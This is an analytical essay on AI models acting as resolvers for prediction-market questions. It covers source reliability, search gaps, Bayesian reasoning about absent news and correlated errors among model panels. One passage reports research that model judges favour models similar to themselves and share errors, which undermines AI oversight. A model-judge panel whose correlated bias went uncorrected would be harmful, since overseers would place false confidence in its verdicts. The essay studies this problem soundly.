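In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model Grok writes. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It is a large example of a model choosing sources without Wikipedia's editors. *What did Elon change?* (2025) used the perennial sources list to compare the citations in the two encyclopedias.

| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
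|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Wikipedia has more than four citations to generally reliable sources for each citation to a generally unreliable one, while Grokipedia has about 1.4. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one blacklisted source, nine times the share on Wikipedia. Some of that difference arises because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite more sources of every kind.

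This comparison favours Wikipedia because its editors wrote the list and try to follow it. But *What did Elon change?* also used outside ratings of website quality, and Grokipedia cited more of the lowest-rated sources by that measure too. Neither comparison measures how many of Grokipedia's statements are false, since a poor source can be right about a particular fact. By February 2026, Wikipedia's editors had deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

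The table also shows that sources with any of the three ratings together receive less than 16% of Wikipedia's citations. Most of the rest probably go to sources that the list doesn't rate, so a resolver that used the list would often still have to judge a source for itself.

### Does such a system produce knowledge?

The philosopher Don Fallis thinks people can learn a great deal from Wikipedia. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (2008), he argues that it is reasonably reliable and should be compared with what people would otherwise read, which is often a random web page. He also thinks reliability isn't the only thing to value, since a source that answers many questions quickly for many people may do more good than a slightly more accurate one that few people can use. Readers who doubt an article can also check its history and discussion page.

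P. D. Magnus is more worried about how readers can tell a good article from a bad one. In *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), he says people usually judge a claim by who made it, whether its style and content seem plausible, how well the source does on matters they already know about, and whether other sources agree. Wikipedia interferes with these checks because many people edit the same text. One editor may fix the clumsy prose and another may delete an absurd sentence, leaving a subtler error that now looks credible. Checking a second source doesn't help if it copied the Wikipedia article.

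Fallis and Magnus can both be right, since a source can be reliable on average and still give readers few clues about where it is wrong. Magnus's worry seems even more serious for a model's verdict. A model can turn a rumour and an official record into equally polished prose, so its explanation may read just as well when its sources are bad.

### "A consensus of credible reporting"

Venezuela held a presidential election on July 28, 2024. The electoral council, the CNE, declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won, but did not publish the tally sheets from polling stations. The opposition claimed to hold more than 83% of those sheets, which showed a clear win for its candidate, Edmundo González, according to CriptoNoticias. The head of the Carter Center's observation mission, which the CNE had invited, also concluded that González had won.

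People had bet about $6.1 million on Polymarket's contract. The forum post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* reproduces the contract's rule, which named official information from Venezuela as the "primary resolution source" but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". Official information pointed to Maduro, while credible reporting arguably pointed to González.

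The first proposed outcome was Maduro, but after a dispute, UMA's token holders settled the contract for González in early August. Traders had been unsure of the answer. The price implied a 75% chance of a Maduro verdict on August 2 and 57% on August 5.

Those who favoured Maduro relied on the word "primary", which seems to put official information first. The forum post also leans this way, but insists that the rule was ambiguous. Those who favoured González could rely on "suffice", which seems to make credible reporting enough. The rule did not cover a conflict between official information and credible reporting. It allowed until December 31 for the result to become known, so the voters could have answered "too early" and waited, although the sources might still have disagreed.

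People made this decision, so it doesn't show how a model would have voted, but a model would have had to interpret the same sentence. In a piece published by a16z crypto, Hall called the situation "impossible". His proposal to commit to a model and prompt beforehand would have settled who decides, but traders would still have had to guess how the model would interpret the clause unless the prompt also ranked the sources.

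Other forecasting sites resolved questions about the same election the opposite way. Manifold, which uses play money, resolved its question to Maduro because the criterion was whoever the CNE declared the winner. Metaculus also chose Maduro, though its question referred to the CNE's official results "or other credible sources". A forecaster who gave Maduro a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.01 under Metaculus's resolution and 0.81 under Polymarket's.

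Wen and colleagues doubt that wording causes most disputes. They gave four models the rules and dates of 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation. The models may simply have been poor at spotting ambiguity, but the Venezuelan case suggests another explanation. The weakness in that market's wording appeared only because the press and the electoral authority disagreed, and the same clause would have been harmless in a country where they agreed.

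Polymarket has kept using similar wording. Its contract on when Venezuela will schedule its next presidential election again makes official information the primary source and adds that "a consensus of credible reporting may also be used". Orrery's *Venezuela election scheduled by December 31, 2026?* copies this contract. The word "may" gives the resolver even more discretion.

### A fixed list or judgment by case

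Sources can instead be named in advance, as they were for Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US presidential election. UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) explained that the contract would settle once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never did, it would settle in favor of whoever was inaugurated on January 20, 2025. All three called the race for Donald Trump, and Fortune (2024) reported that bettors got their money the day after the election.

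Traders could know in advance what would count, and a model could apply the rule with little room for error. The list also shows why a rating made for one purpose may be wrong for another. Wikipedia's editors had by then rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics, but this contract relied on it for only one narrow judgment, and two other organisations had to agree. Including an outlet with a different political lean probably made the result easier for losing bettors to accept.

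A fixed list works badly when a listed source changes or has a reason to mislead. Manifold's rule for Venezuela was predictable, but it followed the CNE's announced result, which may not match how people voted. A long-running contract written in early 2020 with CNET on its list of trusted sources would have kept it there after the AI-written articles appeared, whereas Wikipedia's editors could change the rating. This matters little for a contract that lasts a week.

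Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects past decisions to help with cases the written rules don't cover, much as Wikipedia's perennial sources list summarises old discussions. But one precedent lets the market price influence the verdict, as UMA's bot does. When a market trades near 99.8%, UMA's voters may settle it early and interpret "a consensus of credible reporting" more broadly, even without formal confirmation.

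Wikipedia's editors have several advantages over a lone resolver when they judge case by case. Some of them know the country or read the language, and they can challenge one another's evidence before anyone closes the discussion. They can also avoid choosing between accounts, whereas a contract has to pay one side or divide the money. An article on Venezuela can truthfully report both that the CNE declared Maduro the winner and that the opposition's tally sheets showed a win for González.

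Wikipedia's ratings lose much of their meaning if a developer copies them into a resolver's prompt without the discussions behind them. Wikipedia's perennial sources list refers editors who are in doubt to those discussions. A model that saw only "ADL: generally unreliable" might reject the ADL's hate-symbol database, which the editors had accepted for simple facts. If an editor made that mistake, someone could correct it the next day, but bets might already have been paid out on a resolver's verdict by then.

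## Which reports does a model find and believe, and what does it infer when it finds none?

A model with web search relies on some outlets and not others, depending on which pages a search company has indexed, how the company ranks them and which ones the model uses. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, choose their sources in public and record their reasons. A model that doesn't find the decisive report may rely on a page about something slightly different, or treat the lack of a report as proof that nothing happened.

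### Which outlets AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined about 366,000 links that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the links led to news outlets. Among OpenAI's news links, 22.8% went to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press.

| Provider | News links to its 20 most-cited outlets | News links to left-leaning outlets | News links to right-leaning outlets |
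|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Yang classified outlets by who shared them on Twitter, so "left-leaning" means that registered Democrats shared an outlet much more than registered Republicans did. Nearly all the other links went to outlets in the centre. The imbalance doesn't show that the answers were wrong, and part of it may come from a preference for outlets with high quality ratings, which received roughly 90% or more of the links. The main risk for a resolver is that these models would probably have missed an event that only right-leaning outlets reported.

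*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares AI citations with web traffic in 76 countries. For all five AI systems in the main comparison, citations were more concentrated among outlets than traffic was in most countries. The paper measures concentration as the sum of the squares of the outlets' shares. By this measure, citations were typically 1.23 times as concentrated as traffic for Grok, the lowest of the five, and 2.08 times for Gemini, the highest. If traffic were split equally among ten outlets, a ratio of 2.08 would be equivalent to splitting citations equally among about five. Some of the extra concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few links.

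AI systems often rely on different outlets from the ones readers use most. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of the 76 countries. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that an AI information service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web-search answers.

The language of the question also affects which outlets a model cites. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and the ratio for Chinese state media was 2.5. This part of Carragher's data is small, with 2,961 citations spread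 over 16 countries.

In these languages, state outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% as many. Carragher concludes that AI systems prefer state media, but the gap could also arise because commercial publishers more often put their articles behind a paywall or block AI companies. Either way, a resolver that searches in Russian for news about Russia will probably read more of the government's account, and one that searches in English may miss local details.

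### When a publisher blocks AI crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A publisher can ask companies not to crawl its site by listing their crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but the companies decide whether to comply. The BBC has made such requests and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its articles without permission.

*Revealed* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, describes which sources four AI tools cited when asked 100 news questions. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet. OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers that don't want ChatGPT to use their content (quoted in City AM, *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers, although Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow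 range’ of top newsbrands*, points out that the BBC blocks its crawlers. Google also makes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, which cited the BBC 52.5% of the time.

Licensing deals probably also matter. *The Guardian*, which has agreements with AI companies, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the *Daily Mail* appeared in 0%. The *Mail*'s absence looks like a result of Wikipedia's 2017 decision to restrict its use as a source, but a contract or a crawler setting could also produce it without anyone having judged the paper's accuracy.

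If the resolution criteria name the BBC as the source, a resolver whose search tool leaves out the BBC can't apply them. When any reliable outlet will do, the omission matters less. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from each day's BBC articles on 14 days in February 2026. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, but they still got 90.4% and 85.0% right, presumably because they found the same facts in other outlets. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and got 95.0% right. Blocked access to the BBC may explain some of the gap in accuracy, but the chatbots differ in many other ways.

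### When the search finds the wrong page

Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. In only 3.3%, it had found the right source but misread it. All three models agreed on only about half of the errors, so these shares are approximate, but search problems clearly outnumber reading problems.

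Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five languages. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language pages gave 10–12%, and a chatbot that used them chose the wrong option. The English figure may have been a reasonable estimate, but the question was about the figure in the BBC article. A resolver can make the same mistake when the criteria name one agency's figure and the search returns another's.

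The Hindi questions were also harder because BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The researchers sent all their requests from the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings. Many of the Hindi questions the chatbots failed were about village incidents or details of local administration, where no English page could have helped.

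A chatbot can also find a good page and then cite it badly. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers, in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included attributing false claims to broadcasters that had never made them. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three were each below 25%.

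The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for missing context or for mixing opinion with fact, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, puts major factual errors at 20%. Bad sourcing matters even when a verdict is correct, because anyone disputing the verdict will start from the cited page. The study was the second round of research, after one that the BBC published in February 2025, and the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

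### Which page a model believes

A search may also return pages that contradict each other. An early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave models such as Llama 2 real web pages that took opposite sides on 238 questions. The models tended to agree with the page most relevant to the question. Features that many people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference.

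Relevance is a poor guide to which source a resolver should use. A news story headlined "Shutdown ends November 12" would match a question about that date better than OPM's status page did, but Polymarket's rule named the status page as the source to use.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested the effect of the source more directly by varying whether evidence came from a credible source or an anonymous online post. It also varied how detailed and how recent the evidence was. When the evidence pointed away from the correct answer, the models' confidence tended to fall, but the drop was usually not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when it stated its own confidence, became both less confident and less accurate, as one would expect if it were following the evidence.

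If conflicting evidence barely changes a model's confidence, the reliability of the evidence's source can't have much effect either. The models may have been relying on what they learned in training, which is sensible for settled facts. But a resolver usually has to judge an event that happened after its training ended, so it must rely mostly on the pages.

Reliability ought to matter a great deal. Suppose an agency's page reports that a bill became law and an anonymous post denies it. The agency is right about such things 99% of the time and posts of this kind 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Starting from even odds,

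odds that the bill became law = (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 42

which is a probability of about 98%. A model that gave the two pages equal weight would be stuck at 50%.

The wording of the question can also mislead a model. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some of their English questions so that each assumed something false. One asked what percentage of a set of policies the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the 53% figure in the article came from a different organisation. The correct answer was therefore that there was not enough information. On questions like this, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

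Writers of forecasting questions make such mistakes too, for example by asking about the second vote on a bill that never had a first. The right verdict may then be to annul the question, but a model that accepts the premise will look for the date of the second vote.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Often the search finds no report of the event. The usual response is to infer that the event didn't happen, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg discusses in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). For example, someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can reasonably conclude that it is still standing.

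In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut" and describes a friend who misused it. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme poverty had fallen greatly around the world over the past two decades, the friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it. But the fall had received little coverage, so the friend's ignorance of it was no evidence against it.

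According to Goldberg, the shortcut is fairly safe when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would manage to publish them, and the person would come across the reports during an ordinary day. He thinks local news is a particular problem because many people still expect as much coverage as they got before so many local outlets closed.

The news also has to be important enough to report. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives the example of a video claiming that a volcano on Santorini erupted around 2500 BCE, about nine centuries earlier than researchers had thought. A viewer can't dismiss the claim just because the news never mentioned it, since news outlets might not report a change of expert opinion on such a topic. Levy also stresses that the coverage must actually be good. Someone who wrongly believes it is may have no way of noticing the mistake.

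A resolver can also miss an event that was reported, because the search may not return the article. Suppose a local paper reports 80% of events, the search company has indexed 75% of those articles, and the search returns two-thirds of the indexed ones. The model would then get a report for only 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 40% of the events.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the prior probability of the event, and c the chance that the search would find a report if the event had happened. Ignoring false reports,

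P(event | no report found) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The numerator covers cases in which the event happened and the search missed it. The denominator adds the cases in which nothing happened. With a prior of 30% and a 90% chance of finding coverage,

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 4%

so No is a safe answer. If the search would find coverage only 40% of the time,

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 20%

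and a No would be wrong about one time in five. If the search could not have found a report at all, c is 0 and the probability stays at 30%. An empty search then provides no information.

Estimating c is the hard part. One way is to search for reports of similar events that are known to have happened. If a search finds reports of only eight out of twenty past votes by a town council, finding nothing about the latest vote is weak evidence that it didn't take place.

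### Three wrong verdicts of No

In Kota's experiment, three models read the same search results and had to answer Yes or No. Three of the cases are good examples of this problem. In each one, all three models answered No, but Kalshi had settled the question as Yes. Kota chose these cases to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how common such errors are.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten pages with lists of confirmed hosts, and Powell was on none of them. Some of the pages were published before the show announced him, and others didn't mention him. The models treated these incomplete lists as complete. A full list from the end of the season would have been strong evidence for No, but a list from the middle of the season shows little about later episodes.

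Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. All ten pages were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that "forecasts do not count as evidence of an actual crossing" but then concluded that the index had not risen above 6,699.99. Pages from 2023 and 2024 could not have reported a crossing in 2025, so c was 0 and the pages gave no evidence either way. A table of daily prices would have settled the question.

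The Medicaid question is less clear-cut. The models had to judge whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. (Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority.) The pages put the House bill's cuts at about $625 billion and indicated that the Senate's version would cut over $200 billion more, or roughly $825 billion in total. The models interpreted these figures correctly but answered No because no page confirmed that a bill had become law.

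Kota treats the Medicaid case as a shared bias, in which all the models had the relevant evidence but interpreted it too cautiously. But it also looks like a failure of the search. The rule required a law, and an estimate of what a bill would cut doesn't show that the president signed it, so the models were right to look for confirmation. A working search would have found plenty of articles if such a large bill had been signed, but the models were wrong to treat the missing confirmation as evidence that there was no law, because the search may have failed. Without further searching, the sensible response would have been to abstain, which Kota's models couldn't do.

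### Why defaulting to No biases the verdicts

A resolver that answers No whenever it finds no report will mostly err by answering No about events that did happen. Suppose it settles 1,000 questions about a well-covered country and 1,000 about a thinly covered one, and 300 of the events happen in each country. The resolver answers Yes whenever it finds a report, and it never finds a false one.

| | Search finds 90% of events | Search finds 40% of events |
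|---|---|---|
| Correct Yes | 270 | 120 |
| Event happened, but verdict is No | 30 | 180 |
| Correct No | 700 | 700 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 82% |

Every mistake is a false No, and the thinly covered country has six times as many. Anyone relying on the verdicts would conclude that such events happen less than half as often there, although the true rates are the same. Asking more questions wouldn't fix this bias, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. News coverage of Hindi-speaking villages is probably closer to that of the thinly covered country.

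Overall accuracy can hide the problem, since answering No to everything would score 70% in both countries. A test mostly about national politics and major sports provides little information about c in places with few reporters. Accuracy on only the events that did happen would be more informative. It is 90% in the first column and 40% in the second.

The bias also depends on the question's wording. "Will the mayor resign by December 31?" and "Will the mayor still be in office on December 31?" are about nearly the same thing. Newspapers seldom report that a mayor has stayed in office, so finding no news, if it supports anything, supports the conclusion that nothing changed. That means No to the first question and Yes to the second. A resolver that always defaults to No could therefore give contradictory verdicts.

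A default of No is still reasonable, because one side has to bear the burden of proof, and a bettor who thinks an event happened can usually point to a report more easily than an opponent can prove that it didn't happen. Some criteria go further and make the answer depend on whether an announcement was published, as the shutdown contract did. But the resolver still has to establish that nobody published one, and a search that returns ten pages may not be enough.

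## Do several models or several outlets amount to independent confirmation?

A resolver can check a doubtful reading against a second model's, and a doubtful article against another article. Either check helps much less than it seems to if the second source repeats the first one's mistakes. Three models may agree because they all relied on the same misleading page, and ten newspapers may have printed the same agency story.

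### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group does better than its members. Suppose an odd number of people vote between a right answer and a wrong one. Each has the same probability p of being right, and they make mistakes independently, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

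A majority of three is right when all three voters are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is 0.551 (all three right) + 0.363 (exactly two right) ≈ 0.91. The panel would then make about half as many mistakes as a single judge. But if all three always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 82% of the time, and paying for the second and third judges would not improve accuracy.

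### Three models reading the same pages

The three models in Kota's test were each right on 81% to 82% of the Kalshi questions. If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would predict about 91% for a majority vote. The actual vote was right on 82.9%, only half a percentage point better than the best single model.

The models' errors were strongly correlated. Kota marked each question 1 if a model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, then correlated the lists for each pair of models. A correlation of 0 means two models share no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlations for the three pairs were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions.

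If the three models' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about seven of the 1,189 questions. Kota's figures imply that all three were wrong on 114.

A formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of judges. If n judges make independent errors, the variance of their average error is v/n, where v is the variance for one judge. If every pair has an error correlation of r, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r) instead. The panel's average is then as noisy as that of a smaller independent panel with

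effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. For three judges with r = 0.6, the average of Kota's three pairs, that is 3/2.2 ≈ 1.4. Adding similar models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here.

All three models were given the same search results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared sources from the effect of shared blind spots in the models. Kota suggests that DeepSeek and Llama may have inherited the same blind spots from overlapping training data. But when the pages leave out the decisive fact, as they did for Glen Powell, even models with nothing else in common may all answer No.

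A better test would also let each model run its own search, and would record whether the model received the decisive page. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded this for fact-checking. They also found abstentions when they gave ten models from eight families identical sets of passages, but they did not check whether those passages were sufficient.

### Models share errors without a shared search

Several studies test models without search and still find that they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%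 by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured

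similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and compared only models from different developers with similar accuracy. The better the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

This also matters when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

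*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task close to claim grading: deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models had all the text they needed, so a failed search could not explain their errors. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from a majority vote of nine independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

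Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. But the models' errors were also correlated on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and on those items the nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent judges.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

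| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota, 3 models | Resolving Kalshi questions | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 10 judges built on 5 small open models | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 leading models | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |

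Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number doesn't measure accuracy. Adding weaker models to the leading ones raised it to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

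Part of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so these models appear to share an error. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on 6% of Yes-or-No questions and the key is wrong on 3%. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.29, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated. Key errors matter most for accurate models, which make few errors of their own. They probably can't explain all of the 0.56 correlation for the leading models, since more than half of those models' apparent errors would have to be mistakes in the key.

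Models' forecasting errors look even more correlated, but the usual measure exaggerates the correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of 568 forecasting questions, with no search results, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, so all three models' errors on a question included the same outcome. If one forecaster always answered 30% and another always answered 40%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, since both would change only when the outcome did. Spiro's better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

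### When agreement is worth more

Agreement between models is good evidence on some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different families solve problems separately and chose the answer that most of them gave. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for asking one model 12 times and taking its most common answer. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on the right one.

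On competition mathematics, Liu's models almost never all gave the same wrong answer. On a test with ten options per question, they did so 14.3% of the time. Liu gives a formula for this rate. Let a be the models' average accuracy, r their error correlation, M the number of models, and s the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1,

rate = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × …

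with one bracket for each model. A Yes-or-No question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1. Kota's averages (a = 0.82, r = 0.6, M = 3) then give

0.18 × 0.672 × 0.795 ≈ 9.6%

which matches the 114 unanimous errors in 1,189 questions. The same model predicts 82.9% accuracy for the majority vote, also matching Kota's result. Liu developed it for mathematics and multiple-choice tests, so this is a reassuring sign that it applies to resolvers too.

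A resolver might learn more by asking models for a date than for a Yes or No. Three models could all answer No for different reasons, but they are less likely to separately give the same wrong date because there are many dates to choose from. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. If all three read an article with the wrong date, they will all give that date.

### What happened when the models debated

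Kota also tested a panel of three models that debated their answers. Each model first answered alone, then received the other two models' answers and reasoning, without their names, and could change its answer. The final majority answer was right on only 76.1% of questions, lower than any single model scored in the main test. Kota attributes this to persuasion, in which a correct model switches to a wrong answer after reading another model's confident argument. Earlier research had found that debate improved arithmetic, where a model can check each step of another's argument, but the meaning of an ambiguous news report is harder to check.

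Kota's own counts don't support this explanation. The three models gave 3,567 answers and changed only 88 after reading the others' arguments. Of these, 45 went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain why the debating panel got about 80 more questions wrong than the independent vote did. The final scores imply that each model was right only about 75% to 76% of the time before the debate began, compared with 81% to 82% for the same models in the main test.

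So the drop happened in the first round, perhaps because of the prompt. The debate prompt told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided", while the main prompt left out "only". A model that followed that wording strictly might answer No more often when the pages didn't report an event. Kota didn't test the two prompts against each other, so this is a guess.

The debate had almost no effect, though it took several times as much computation. That may be because the second-round prompt told models to change their answer only if they found a specific error. On the 58 questions where the models first disagreed and then agreed, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 53% on the 129 questions where they never agreed. A resolver that reported "all three models agree" after such a debate would make the answer seem more certain than it was.

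### When a second expert only repeats the first

Alvin Goldman considers the same problem with human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are, because they would agree whether or not the guru was right.

Bayes' rule shows why. After the first source has reported an event, a second report multiplies the odds by

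P(second reports it | first did, and it happened) / P(second reports it | first did, and it did not happen)

A follower who always repeats the guru does so with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman argues that a second source adds support only if it is at least somewhat more likely to repeat a true report than a false one.

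Suppose a newspaper prints 95% of the true stories it gets from a news agency and 60% of the false ones, because an editor catches some mistakes. Seeing a story in the newspaper then multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6. If the agency's story had made an event 90% likely, the newspaper's version raises that to about 93%. An independent newspaper that reports such an event 90% of the time when it happened and 1% of the time when it didn't would raise the probability from 90% to 99.9%.

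The philosopher David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who defends default trust) replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers can still provide evidence, because people who know nothing about a subject may be good at choosing whom to follow. If many sensible people independently choose the same expert, that is a reason to think the expert is reliable. Similarly, many newspapers pay for Reuters, which suggests that Reuters is reliable. But for a resolver that already treats Reuters as reliable, another newspaper's copy of a particular Reuters story adds little evidence.

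Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), doubts that real experts resemble the guru's followers. Someone who relies on another person's word can still watch for signs of error, reject a claim that seems wrong, and take responsibility for accepting it. Their belief then depends on the first source but adds some support of its own. This is plausible for an editor who phones the ministry before printing an agency story, but it doesn't apply to a website that publishes the agency's feed automatically. Goldman could accept Lackey's point, because his ratio is greater than 1 when an editor sometimes rejects false stories. A resolver may struggle to tell the editor's page from the automated one, since the two may look identical.

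### One agency story in many newspapers

News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters sell their reports to other outlets, which print them whole or rewrite them. A search can therefore return many versions of one report that look like separate confirmations. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) found in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* that about 60% of the stories they studied in British national newspapers came wholly or mainly from agency copy or public-relations material. The data are from 2006, and newsrooms have since lost many reporters, so the share may be higher now.

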